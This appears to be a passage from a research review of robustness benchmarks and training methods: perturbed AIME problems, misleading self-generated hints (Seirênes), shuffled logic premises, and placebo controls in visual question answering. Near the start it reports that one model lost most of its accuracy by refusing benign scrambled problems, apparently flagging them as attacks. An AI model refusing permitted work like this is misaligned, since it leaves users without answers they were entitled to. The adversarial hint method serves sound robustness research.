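Some models still struggle when the text of a problem is changed. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) applies 13 reversible changes to the 2024 and 2025 problems of the AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students. The mild changes insert "not not" before adjectives and numbers, or replace words with their opposites and supply a key. The harsher ones reverse the letters of every word, interleave the problem with another one, or write it in a zigzag across a grid. The prompt explains how to undo every change except "not not".

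On average, accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 47% for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking and 53% for the small open-weight model Nemotron-7B. Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52%, mostly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters wrongly flagged the scrambled text as an attack. These figures are for models from earlier in 2026, and newer ones have appeared since.

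Much of the drop in accuracy probably comes from decoding the text rather than from the mathematics. When the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid, Gemini solved 99% of the AIME 2024 problems and Qwen3 solved 16%. When the text of the same problems ran up and down the columns, Gemini solved 65% and Qwen3 about 1%. Nemotron-7B solved none of the problems when the text ran around the edge of a rectangle, despite writing an average of 27,000 tokens (pieces of words). Reaching the 32,000-token limit counted as a failure. Asking the models only to recover the original text would have separated decoding failures from mathematical ones. All the models did relatively well on the changes of wording, which are closest to the shortcuts in earlier sections.

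Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RIDE*, kept the text readable but set out to make problems harder for models. They had 35 language models answer 2,000 problems, and estimated an ability θ for each model and a difficulty d for each problem from

P(right answer) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − d))).

A model whose ability is one unit above a problem's difficulty gets it right 73% of the time. A small network then learned to predict from the text of two problems which one is harder, and ranked about 72% of pairs correctly. Finally, reinforcement learning trained Qwen3-8B to rewrite problems, rewarding versions that the network ranked as harder and GPT-5-mini judged correct. GPT-5 and human checkers filtered the rewritten tests, which are based on 30 AIME problems and 40 from the easier AMC.

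| Model | AIME, original | AIME, rewritten | AMC, original | AMC, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 28 of 30 | 26 of 30 | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 27 | 40 | 40 |
| Grok-4 | 30 | 29 | 40 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Thinking | 28 | 25 | 40 | 40 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 16 | 11 | 35 | 33 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 9 | 1 | 23 | 18 |

The average drop of 21.7% given in the abstract is relative to each model's original score, so weak models dominate it. GPT-3.5-turbo went from three right answers on the AIME to one, which counts as a 67% drop. The first four models in the table lost at most three AIME problems each, and even a loss of three with no gains would occur by chance a quarter of the time.

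Many of the rewritten problems also require more work, with extra steps, tighter constraints or a more complex quantity to find. Li and colleagues tried to control for this by looking only at rewrites that changed the wording or the numbers, or added irrelevant information. Accuracy still fell, from 80.0% to 68.6% on easy problems and from 62.5% to 43.8% on hard ones, and McNemar's test gave a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹¹.

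That p-value greatly overstates the evidence. Of the 70 rewritten problems, 31 combine surface changes with deeper ones, so at most 39 have surface changes alone. The test must therefore have counted different models' answers to the same problem as independent. New numbers can also make the arithmetic harder, as they did in GSM-Symbolic.

### Three explanations for a gain

A model that improves after training on altered problems may have learned to rely less on order or surface form, or it may have benefited from more practice or from harder problems.

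A baseline trained on the same amount of data for the same number of steps controls for extra practice, and a baseline trained on equally hard, unaltered problems controls for difficulty. If augmentation reduces a model's reliance on surface form, it should narrow the gap between scores on the original and altered tests more than either baseline does.

### Shuffled premises and solution steps

He, He and colleagues (2025), in *Order Doesn't Matter, But Reasoning Does*, enlarge logic datasets by reordering whatever can be reordered safely. Take an invented item with three premises:

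1. Every boat in the harbour is red.
2. The Heron is a boat in the harbour.
3. Every boat in the harbour is insured.

The claim is "The Heron is red and insured", which is true. Shuffling the premises is safe, as in the earlier Heron item, but the solution needs more care:

- Step A: The Heron is red (from premises 1 and 2).
- Step B: The Heron is insured (from premises 2 and 3).
- Step C: The Heron is red and insured (from steps A and B).

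The graph of these dependencies has one arrow from A to C and another from B to C. Only the orders A-B-C and B-A-C are consistent with both arrows. The other four put the conclusion, C, before at least one step it depends on, and training on them would reward the model for asserting results it hasn't derived. The share of possible orders that are valid, which He and colleagues call the topological freedom index, is 2/6 here, or one third.

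Their program builds new orders in rounds. In each round, it takes all the steps whose prerequisites have already been placed and arranges them in every possible order. This never breaks a dependency in the graph, but it misses some valid orders. If a step D ("The Heron is not blue") followed from A alone, A-D-B-C would be valid, but the program would always put B before D. The graph can also be wrong, because GPT-4o-mini wrote the solutions and listed which earlier steps each step uses.

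He and colleagues trained three language models separately on each of three logic datasets, with about 1,000 items per dataset. They then repeated the training after adding either one shuffled copy of each item or about 600 reordered solutions per dataset. Each cell gives average accuracy on the original test, then on the same test with shuffled premises.

| Model | Answers only | Plus shuffled premises | Written solutions | Plus shuffled steps |
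|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.9% / 61.8% | 70.7% / 69.0% | 66.5% / 64.7% | 68.6% / 67.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 54.9% / 52.9% | 63.1% / 62.6% | 64.6% / 61.6% | 66.3% / 63.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 44.2% / 44.5% | 58.7% / 58.4% | 65.1% / 62.9% | 68.1% / 67.4% |

Training on shuffled premises raised accuracy by 7 to 14 points on both the original and the shuffled test. Most of this gain must have come from something other than reduced sensitivity to order, because before training, shuffling the test lowered accuracy by at most two points on average. For Llama 3, the gap between the two tests even grew slightly after training, from 1.1 to 1.7 points. He and colleagues don't report consistency, however, so the averages may hide some sensitivity to order.

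The gains may come partly from the shuffled copies, which could prevent the model from memorising a small training set. Mistral gained the most, partly because its baseline failed. With ordinary training it scored 52.9% on a dataset with two labels and 25.2% on one with four, so it had learned almost nothing.

He and colleagues also compared models after equal numbers of training steps, and those trained on shuffled premises still did better. This rules out extra training time as the explanation. However, the baseline spent those steps repeating the same 1,000 items, so the comparison shows only that training on a shuffled copy helps more than repeating the original. It does not test shuffled copies against new items, which were available for two of the datasets because He and colleagues had sampled them from larger collections. Harder problems are unlikely to explain the gain, because shuffling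 leaves the facts and the proof unchanged, although an awkward order can make a proof harder to find.

The gains from reordered steps are smaller, at two to three points on the original test. There is no comparison with a model trained for the same number of training steps, so extra training could account for them.

The ablations support using the dependency graph to order steps, at least where dependencies are common. In the FOLIO dataset, half of the solutions have a freedom index below 0.1. There, putting the steps in a random order instead of a valid one lowered accuracy on shuffled premises by 7.6 points for Llama 3 and 4.7 for Llama 2, but made almost no difference for Mistral. On the other two datasets, where many solutions have few or no dependencies, the changes ranged from a loss of 3.2 points to a gain of 1.4. Shuffling both premises and steps did worse than shuffling steps alone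 in 15 of 18 comparisons. He et al. think reordering both at once is too much for the model to align.

Another ablation raises doubts about all these numbers. It measures how far a shuffled order is from the original with Kendall's tau,

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2),

where C is the number of pairs of premises that keep their relative order, D is the number that swap, and n is the number of premises. A value of 1 means the original order and −1 a complete reversal. He and colleagues trained models on shuffles from narrow ranges of τ, and the results jump around. Llama 3 scored 75.9% with shuffles from the range starting at −0.4, 64.3% with the next range and 74.8% with the one after that. Nothing about the orders explains such a dip. If training runs vary by ten points, single runs can't establish gains of eight.

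Accuracy also depended on the number of shuffled copies per item. On one dataset, it rose from 77.3% with one copy to 83.5% with three, then fell to 77.7% with five.

He and colleagues tested only shuffling, which would not remove a cue like the number of rules in the earlier logic puzzles.

### Distractions that a model writes for itself

*Seirênes* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the original problem unchanged and adds a misleading hint. The same model acts as both the adversary, which writes plausible hints that lead to a wrong answer, and the reasoner, which has to solve the problem despite them.

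For each problem, the model makes eight attempts without a hint, writes two hints, and makes eight attempts with each. The reward for a hint is the share of right answers without it minus the share with it. If the model is right six times out of eight without a hint and twice with it, the hint earns 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. If the model is right only once without a hint, no hint can earn more than 0.125, so the adversary gains most from problems that the model can solve without one. The reasoner is rewarded for right answers, with or without hints.

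One problem asks how many positive integers below 1,000 keep their value when read in a base one higher than their largest digit. For instance, 72 becomes 7 × 8 + 2 = 58, so it doesn't count. The answer is 279, made up of the numbers 1 to 8 and the 271 numbers that contain a 9, whose base is 10. The hint wrongly limits the answer to numbers made of the digits 0, 1 and 2. One attempt with the hint gave 271, which leaves out the numbers 1 to 8. Zhang and colleagues blame the hint, but it doesn't suggest that particular mistake.

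These are the average scores on seven sets of mathematics problems without hints. Zhang and colleagues gave DAPO, an ordinary reinforcement-learning method, the same training budget.

| Model | Before training | DAPO | Seirênes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.8% | 17.4% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.8% | 52.1% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 56.7% | 60.1% | 63.9% |

The abstract reports gains of 7 to 10 points over the untrained models. The gains over DAPO are 4 to 6 points, and Dr.GRPO, a similar method, came within 4.3 points of Seirênes on Qwen3-4B. These are still large improvements, and more practice is unlikely to explain them. In a separate comparison, Zhang and colleagues gave each method 40 hours on the same hardware and included a version of DAPO with 24 attempts per problem to equalize the total number of attempts. Seirênes did best on the AIME 2025 problems.

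Even with an equal budget, hints may help only because they make the problems harder. All these methods compare a group of attempts at the same problem and reinforce those that score above the group's average. If all eight attempts are right, the model learns nothing from them. A model that is right 95% of the time gets all eight right in 66% of groups. If a hint lowers its success rate to 75%, this happens in only 10% of groups. Hints could therefore help by letting the model learn from easy problems again, without teaching it anything about distractions. Training on harder problems without hints would test this.

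Hints written in advance, even by Gemini 3 Flash, helped less than hints that evolved with the model. The fixed hints lost their effect as training went on. Gemini's hints lowered the average success rate by more than five points in 3.9% of steps in the first half of training and 1.0% in the second half. For the evolving hints, the share rose from 18.4% to 20.4%. This fits both explanations, because a hint that stops misleading the model also stops making the problem harder.

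Zhang and colleagues don't report scores on a fixed set of hinted problems before and after training, and scores during training aren't comparable because the hints kept changing. This makes it hard to tell how much better the model became at resisting the kind of hints it trained on. They also ran Qwen3-4B on four tests that change problems in other ways. MATH-Perturb alters the structure and numbers of problems, while the other three add irrelevant text written by Gemini 3 Flash. SAGE is a method that trains with helpful hints.

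| Test | Before training | SAGE | Seirênes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-Perturb, simple changes: accuracy | 93.9 | 95.7 | 97.4 |
| MATH-Perturb, hard changes: accuracy | 73.9 | 76.3 | 79.1 |
| School mathematics (GSMIR): loss from added text | 3.0 | 4.3 | 3.1 |
| MMLU: loss from added text | 9.4 | 7.5 | 4.9 |
| Elementary science: loss from added text | 19.0 | 19.6 | 16.2 |

The MATH-Perturb scores, which also rose with SAGE, may have risen just because the model got better at mathematics. The losses are better evidence of robustness because they compare each model with its own score on the unaltered questions. Seirênes nearly halved the loss on MMLU, a test far from its training problems, but had no effect on the loss on GSMIR, whose short word problems are closer to its training problems. The comparison includes no model given ordinary DAPO training on the same budget, so that training might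 have reduced the losses too.

The hints written by the trained Qwen3-4B also hurt stronger models, lowering the average score of Gemini 3 Flash from 78.4% to 73.2% and that of GPT-5.1 from 39.6% to 35.7%. Without hints, GPT-5.1 solved 43% of the AIME 2024 problems, far below the 93% that GPT-5 reached in the RIDE experiments, so it probably ran with little or no extended reasoning. Gemini's result is therefore more informative. Following a plausible hint also differs from relying on a shortcut, since people usually give hints to help.

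### Rewritten problems as training data

Li and colleagues also used the RIDE rewriter to make more than 10,000 training problems, and trained three small models on them with reinforcement learning. They report scores only for the original AIME 2025 problems. Qwen3-0.6B in thinking mode went from 3 to 6 correct answers out of 30, Qwen3-1.7B from 2 to 4, and Gemma3-4B from 4 to 6.

This design excludes none of the three explanations. The baselines are the same models without the extra training, so practice alone could have produced the gains. So could harder problems, since the rewriter was meant to increase difficulty. Training on the original versions of the same problems would have been an easy control. There is also no score on rewritten problems after training, so it is unclear whether the models became less sensitive to wording. A gain of two or three problems is too small to rule out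 chance.

Some of the training problems probably have wrong answers. GPT-5 judged only 42.5% of the rewriter's test problems to be correct, so the quality of the training set depends heavily on the filter, DeepSeek-V3.1. Li and colleagues tested its successor, V3.2, on other models' solutions, about 64% of which were right. Of the solutions V3.2 accepted, about 90% were right. If V3.1 is as good at judging the rewriter's problems, about a fifth of those it accepts would be incorrect, because fewer are correct to begin with.

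The seed problems also contain errors. One is to find how many times you must draw 10 marbles from a bag of 100, returning them after each draw, to have a 95% chance of seeing every marble. The official answer is 76, which seems to come from an approximation not stated in the problem. An exact calculation gives 72. The rewritten version raises the target to 99% and specifies which approximation to use, so it is a better question, though it requires more knowledge.

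### Redundant conditions without altered training problems

Models can also become more robust to altered problems without seeing any in training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, start from mistakes that a model makes while solving a problem, about facts it gets right when asked separately. One model listed the proper divisors of 220 correctly but gave their sum as 304 instead of 284. Such mistakes made up nearly 70% of the errors they classified. They attribute these mistakes to the surrounding context, though some may be random slips that a second attempt would have corrected.

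Their method, SSC-GRPO, builds on GRPO, the standard version of the group comparison described above. It asks the model whether each step of a solution agrees with the model's other attempts at the same problem. Agreement counts as +1, contradiction as −1 and neither as 0, and attempts that reached the right answer count four times as much as the others. The result changes how strongly training reinforces each step by at most 20%.

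To test the effect of context, Hu and colleagues had Qwen3-235B add one to three irrelevant but misleading conditions to each problem.

| Model | GSM8K, original | GSM8K, altered | MATH-500, original | MATH-500, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 94.8% | 81.5% | 86.2% | 80.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 89.7% | 75.1% | 78.0% | 71.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct after GRPO | 89.8% | Not reported | 84.8% | Not reported |
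| Qwen3-4B-Instruct after SSC-GRPO | 90.6% | 79.1% | 85.4% | 81.0% |

Thinking gave little protection against irrelevant conditions. On GSM8K, the thinking model lost 13.3 points and the instruct model lost 14.6, so whatever makes DeepSeek-V3.2 robust to reordered options doesn't seem to protect a small model from irrelevant conditions. Some of the altered problems may be faulty, however. Hu and colleagues told Qwen3-235B to keep the answer unchanged but describe no separate check, and *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* found that many such additions are ambiguous.

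After SSC-GRPO, the loss fell from 14.6 to 11.5 points on GSM8K and from 6.8 to 4.4 on MATH-500. The training problems were unaltered, so this improvement can't have come from learning to recognise the added conditions or from practising on harder problems. It could have come from more practice alone, because the comparison is with the model before training. Ordinary GRPO on the same data accounts for 6.8 of the 7.4 points gained on the original MATH-500, and it may also have reduced the loss on the altered problems. SSC-GRPO took over 40% longer per training step than GRPO, so it had more computing time even in the comparison on the original problems.

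## Checks for leftover cues and unrelated gains

A repaired benchmark can contain new cues, and a training method can raise scores for reasons unrelated to its purpose. Researchers can look for new cues by retraining a blind model on the repaired data. To detect unrelated gains, they can add a placebo control, an irrelevant treatment that should not help. Both checks are best developed for questions about images and videos.

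### Training on the test set

The usual blind test hides the image and asks an existing model the questions anyway. It measures what the model can already guess, but not what it could learn from the benchmark's own patterns. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, proposed a stricter check in November 2025:

1. Split the test questions at random into five parts.
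2. Train a language model on the text and right answers of four parts, without any images.
3. Have it answer the fifth part. Each question's bias score is the probability the model gives to the right option. Numerical answers get partial credit for being close.
4. Repeat until every part has been held out once.
5. Revise or remove the questions with high bias scores, then run the check again.

The average bias score estimates how much of the benchmark a model can solve from the text alone. Subtracting the same model's score before training leaves what it learned from the test itself. These are the results for Qwen2-7B (Brown and colleagues calculated the gains before rounding):

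| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

VSI-Bench asks about objects and distances in videos of rooms, and CV-Bench asks similar questions about images. Both build their questions from templates, and some patterns in the answers are easy to spot. More than half of the counting answers in VSI-Bench are "2", and its dishwashers are nearly all about 90 centimetres long. When CV-Bench asks which of two objects is closer, books are the right answer in 60 of the 64 questions that include them.

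The gain on VSI-Bench is fairly reliable. It fell only to 17.0 points when all questions about the same scene stayed in the same part of the data. The gain on CV-Bench is less certain, because it ranged from 13 to 18 points across reruns.

The check can give a different result from an ordinary blind test. Before training, Qwen2-7B scored about the same on MMStar as on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions (24.2 and 25.5), but training added 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on the VSI-Bench questions. On MMMU, a set of expert-level questions from many subjects, GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the image, yet training on the test barely improved Qwen2-7B's score. Brown and colleagues conclude that blind success on MMMU comes mostly from knowledge acquired in pre-training.

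### Removing questions or adding them

To repair VSI-Bench, Brown and colleagues wrote filters for each question type and removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions, creating VSI-Bench-Debiased. They tested it with LLaVA-Video-7B, which they had fine-tuned on 10,000 questions made from the same templates but about other scenes. On the full benchmark, this fine-tuning had raised the model's score by 20.4 points with video and 18.8 points without it, so most of the apparent progress didn't require watching the video.

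On the filtered questions, the fine-tuned model's blind score fell from 44.7 to 32.0. This fall proves little by itself, since the filters were meant to remove questions a blind model could answer. The score with video fell less, from 57.1 to 48.7, so the gap between the two scores widened from 12.4 to 16.7 points. But removing the same share of questions at random left the gap at 12.4 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.6.

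The wider gap therefore depends on which questions were removed, but it did not appear for every model. Of seven models, only the two with the highest blind scores gained more than 2.2 points, and one of the other five lost half a point. Automatically removing the questions with the highest bias scores and then recalculating the scores widened the fine-tuned model's gap to between 14.1 and 14.7.

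On MMMU, the effect of pruning was within the range produced by random removal. Brown and colleagues removed the 100 questions on which training had helped Qwen2-7B most, and the gap for another model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, rose from 6.7 to 7.5. A thousand random removals of the same size gave gaps from 4.6 to 8.8. We would expect this result if MMMU had few learnable patterns to remove, but it is weak evidence for that, because this model's gap hardly changed on VSI-Bench-Debiased either.

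Brown and colleagues did not rerun the check on VSI-Bench-Debiased, although they recommend doing so. This omission is serious because deletion can create cues, as Gururangan and colleagues pointed out for "no" in SNLI. If the filters delete most counting questions whose answer is "2", a model can learn to avoid "2". Results from the fine-tuned model would not reveal this, since it learned the original pattern.

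The new check should also use a different blind model from the one that guided the repair, because a benchmark balanced against particular blind models, as SugarCrepe was, can still contain cues that those models miss. The choice of model strongly affects which questions are chosen. Brown and colleagues compared 200 questions chosen with the language model to 1,000 chosen with a simpler classifier and found 68 questions in both sets, while random selection would have given an overlap of about 39.

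Adding questions can balance the answers without deleting any. Suppose a benchmark has 100 counting questions, and the answer is "2" for 60 of them, "3" for 20 and "4" for 20. Deleting 40 of the "2" questions leaves 60, with 20 per answer. Adding 40 questions with the answer "3" and 40 with "4" gives 180, with 60 per answer. Always answering "2" then scores 33% on either version, but for a model that is right half the time, the standard error is 6.5 points on the smaller test and 3.7 on the larger. Deletion can also change what the benchmark measures. The VSI-Bench filters removed 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2% of the easy ones.

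However, adding items requires someone to find or make 80 new ones with correct labels, and their habits may introduce new cues. Brown and colleagues leave rebalancing to future work, but an older dataset, VQA v2, uses this approach by pairing each question with two similar images that have different answers. Even so, Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, found about 1.1 million simple rules that predict its answers. One rule is to answer "tennis" if the question contains "what" and "sport" and the image contains a racket. It is right for 98% of the 667 training questions that fit. About 90% of the rules combine words with objects in the image, so no text-only model could have detected them.

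### A test that reverses the answers

The case for a placebo comes from VQA-CP, an outside test made in 2018 by re-splitting VQA v2. The questions are sorted into 65 types by their first few words, and all questions with the same type and answer go together into either training or test. So if "no" is the usual answer to a type of question in training, "yes" is usually right in the test, and a model that has learned the training frequencies does badly. UpDn, a standard model of the time, scored about 63% on VQA v2 and 40% on VQA-CP.

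Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Samples Synthesizing for Robust Visual Question Answering*, tried to fix this with machine-made counterfactuals. Their method, CSS, masks the objects or words that most affect the model's score for the right answer. For the question "What color is the man's tie?", it hides the tie and changes the answer from "green" to "not green". To choose the new answer, CSS shows the model only the important parts, then removes any right answers the model finds from the list of right answers for the masked version. Often none remain, and training then lowers the score of every possible answer.

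LMH trains UpDn together with a question-only model, so that UpDn learns mainly what the question alone cannot predict. CSS raised LMH's score from 52.45% to 58.95%, but raised the score of UpDn alone only from 39.68% to 41.16%. The published scores imply that yes-or-no questions make up about 30% of the test and account for about two thirds of LMH's gain.

In *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) showed how easily a method can score well on such questions. They counted how often each answer occurred with each question type in training, then guessed at random with those frequencies inverted. The table's first three rows come from their experiments and the last two from Chen and colleagues. The last column is for 8,000 training questions that Teney and colleagues set aside, where answers have their usual frequencies.

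| Method | VQA-CP test | Yes/no | Number | Other | Set-aside questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 38.8% | 43.0% | 12.2% | 44.0% | 64.7% |
| Inverted guessing | 31.8% | 83.3% | 49.3% | 0.0% | 24.4% |
| UpDn with random images | 55.4% | 83.9% | 41.6% | 44.2% | 54.2% |
| LMH | 52.5% | 69.8% | 44.5% | 45.5% | Not reported |
| LMH with CSS | 59.0% | 84.4% | 49.4% | 48.2% | Not reported |

Inverted guessing uses only the first few words of the question and no image, yet it scores about the same as LMH with CSS on yes-or-no and number questions. Scores on those two question types therefore can't be evidence that a model uses the image, though the similarity doesn't prove that CSS works by inverting frequencies. The gain of 2.7 points on other questions is harder to get by guessing.

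The third row describes something close to a placebo augmentation. Teney and colleagues copied the training questions, gave each copy an image from a different question, and trained UpDn to lower the probability of the original answer. Although nobody edited anything relevant, the VQA-CP score rose by 16.6 points. Almost all of this gain came from yes-or-no and number questions, and accuracy on the set-aside questions fell by 10.5 points. A milder version of the training raised accuracy by two points on questions that were neither yes-or-no nor number questions, but lowered it by two points on the set-aside questions of the same type.

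Two common practices had hidden this trade-off. VQA-CP had no validation set, so most researchers used test scores to choose their settings and decide when to stop training. They also measured ordinary accuracy only after retraining on VQA v2, where the answers are more balanced and there is less skew to invert. The model trained with random images lost only 2.7 points when retrained this way. *Counterfactual VQA* (2020) raises the related objection that CSS and similar methods change the answer frequencies in training, although VQA-CP was meant to test whether models can cope with misleading frequencies.

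### Hints about the wrong part of the image

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, ran a placebo test on HINT and SCR, two methods that train a model to respond more strongly to the parts of an image that people consider relevant. They compared hints marking those parts with irrelevant hints, which marked the parts people had considered unimportant, and with random hints. All scores are averages over five runs on VQA-CP.

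| Hints | HINT, all | SCR, all | SCR, yes/no | SCR, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 40.1% | 41.1% | 47.2% |
| Relevant | 48.2% | 49.1% | 70.3% | 48.0% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% | 73.4% | 46.4% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% | 74.7% | 45.1% |
| Random, changed every pass | 48.1% | 49.2% | 74.7% | 45.1% |

Overall scores differ by at most 0.2 points between kinds of hint, and no difference is significant. Every kind of hint lowered accuracy on the training questions, from 84% to between 70% and 76%. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the methods work by making the model forget the training frequencies. To test this, they removed the hints and, alongside normal training, trained the model to give every answer a score of zero on 1% of the examples. This model scored 48.9%.

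The equal totals may, however, hide a small real benefit from relevant hints. In the last two columns, relevant hints with SCR scored about four points lower than random ones on yes-or-no questions but three points higher on other questions. With HINT, the lead on other questions was only 0.6 points.

Shrestha and colleagues tested hints rather than added examples, so their result does not show that counterfactuals fail. CSS is somewhat similar, because it also often trains a model to give every answer a score of zero. But the effect can't be entirely the same, since that training added almost nine points to UpDn and CSS added 1.5. A direct test would mask random objects and words instead of important ones.

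### Replies and later tests

*VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) showed that relevant hints can help. Its method trains a model to answer from the relevant objects alone, to give low-confidence answers when shown only irrelevant ones, and to rely on the same objects as people do. They tested it on CLEVR-XAI, a set of computer-generated scenes in which the relevant objects are known exactly. They also split the data so that answer frequencies differed between the training set and a separate test set, and chose settings without using that test set.

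| Training | Ordinary test | Outside test |
|---|---|---|
| No hints | 71.4% | 36.8% |
| Random objects hidden, no hints | 71.7% | 39.1% |
| VisFIS with random hints | 69.7% | 33.3% |
| VisFIS with relevant hints | 72.8% | 43.8% |

Relevant hints improved both scores, unlike the VQA-CP methods, which improved one at the expense of the other. The benefit depends on the control. It is 7.0 points over no hints and 10.5 over random hints, which did harm here. It is 4.7 points over hiding random objects, which is probably the fairest comparison. On two sets of real photographs, relevant hints beat the better control by two to three points on the outside test.

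A placebo test can also fail to find a benefit because the real treatment was poor. *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) argues that this is common. Researchers often mark an object as relevant if it overlaps the right area of the image. In GQA, another collection of questions about photographs, this method marks an average of 5.4 objects per question, compared with 2.6 when the objects must also be of the right kind. More than half of the objects marked by overlap alone are therefore irrelevant, which makes the real treatment partly a placebo.

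Teney and colleagues recommended setting aside some training questions for evaluation and focusing on questions with answers other than yes, no or a number. *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision* (2020) reports such results for counterfactuals made by masking the relevant parts of images. Training with these counterfactuals raised accuracy from 43.3% to 45.0% on the VQA-CP test and from 54.7% to 55.9% on the set-aside questions. The test gain is small, but it did not reduce ordinary accuracy.

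Later tests leave the training data unchanged and select unusual questions from the original data. *Roses Are Red, Violets Are Blue... but Should VQA Expect Them To?* (2020) introduced GQA-OOD, which scores rare answers separately from common ones. According to *Generative Bias for Robust Visual Question Answering* (2022), LMH and CSS both score below UpDn on GQA-OOD. Dancette and colleagues tested models on questions for which their mined rules give the wrong answer, such as one about a soccer field in a picture with a racket. They found that most methods for reducing bias hardly helped.

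*Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut* (Si, Meng and colleagues, 2022) introduced nine out-of-distribution tests, each for a different kind of cue in the question, the image or both. SSL, which balances the training data by pairing questions with the wrong images, had raised UpDn's VQA-CP score from 41.6% to 57.6%, but it lowered UpDn's average on the nine new tests from 46.8% to 45.6%. When Si and colleagues chose the best version of each model by its score on these tests, SSL instead appeared 0.2 points better than UpDn alone. LXMERT, a model with more pre-training on images and text, averaged 53.7% without any special method.

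### A placebo augmentation for text

A control for counterfactual augmentation should reproduce everything about the counterfactuals except the link between the edit and the answer. Comparing training sets of equal size accounts only for the number of examples. Counterfactuals also change how often each word occurs with each label, and they expose the model to the editors' style, which BERT could recognise in 77% of film reviews.

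In an earlier counterfactual, the edited premise "Two dogs are lying still in a field" entails "The dogs are not moving". A placebo could keep this hypothesis and its new label but pair them with a premise that the same editor wrote for another item, such as "A woman is holding a guitar". Reassigning premises this way across the whole set preserves all the edited premises, the hypotheses and the label counts. The word "not" is therefore exactly as balanced as in the real counterfactuals, but the premises are now unrelated to the labels.

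Many of these labels would be wrong, and they might do harm, as random hints did in the VisFIS experiments. A fair study therefore needs harmless controls too:

| Added examples | Hypothesis words balanced across labels | Editors' style | Labels correct | Edit explains the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactuals | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Counterfactuals with swapped premises | Yes | Yes | Often not | No |
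| Edits that keep the answer, such as "field" to "meadow" | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ordinary examples chosen to balance the same words | Yes | No | Yes | No edit |

Each set of added examples should be the same size, and a baseline with no added examples would show whether any of the controls do harm. Researchers should choose their settings on ordinary validation data, then compare all the groups on both the original test and an outside test. If swapped premises improve the outside score as much as real counterfactuals do, the improvement did not depend on the edits making sense. If the balanced ordinary examples do as well, collecting them may be simpler than paying editors. The case for counterfactuals would be strong if they beat every control on the outside test without losing more accuracy on the original one.
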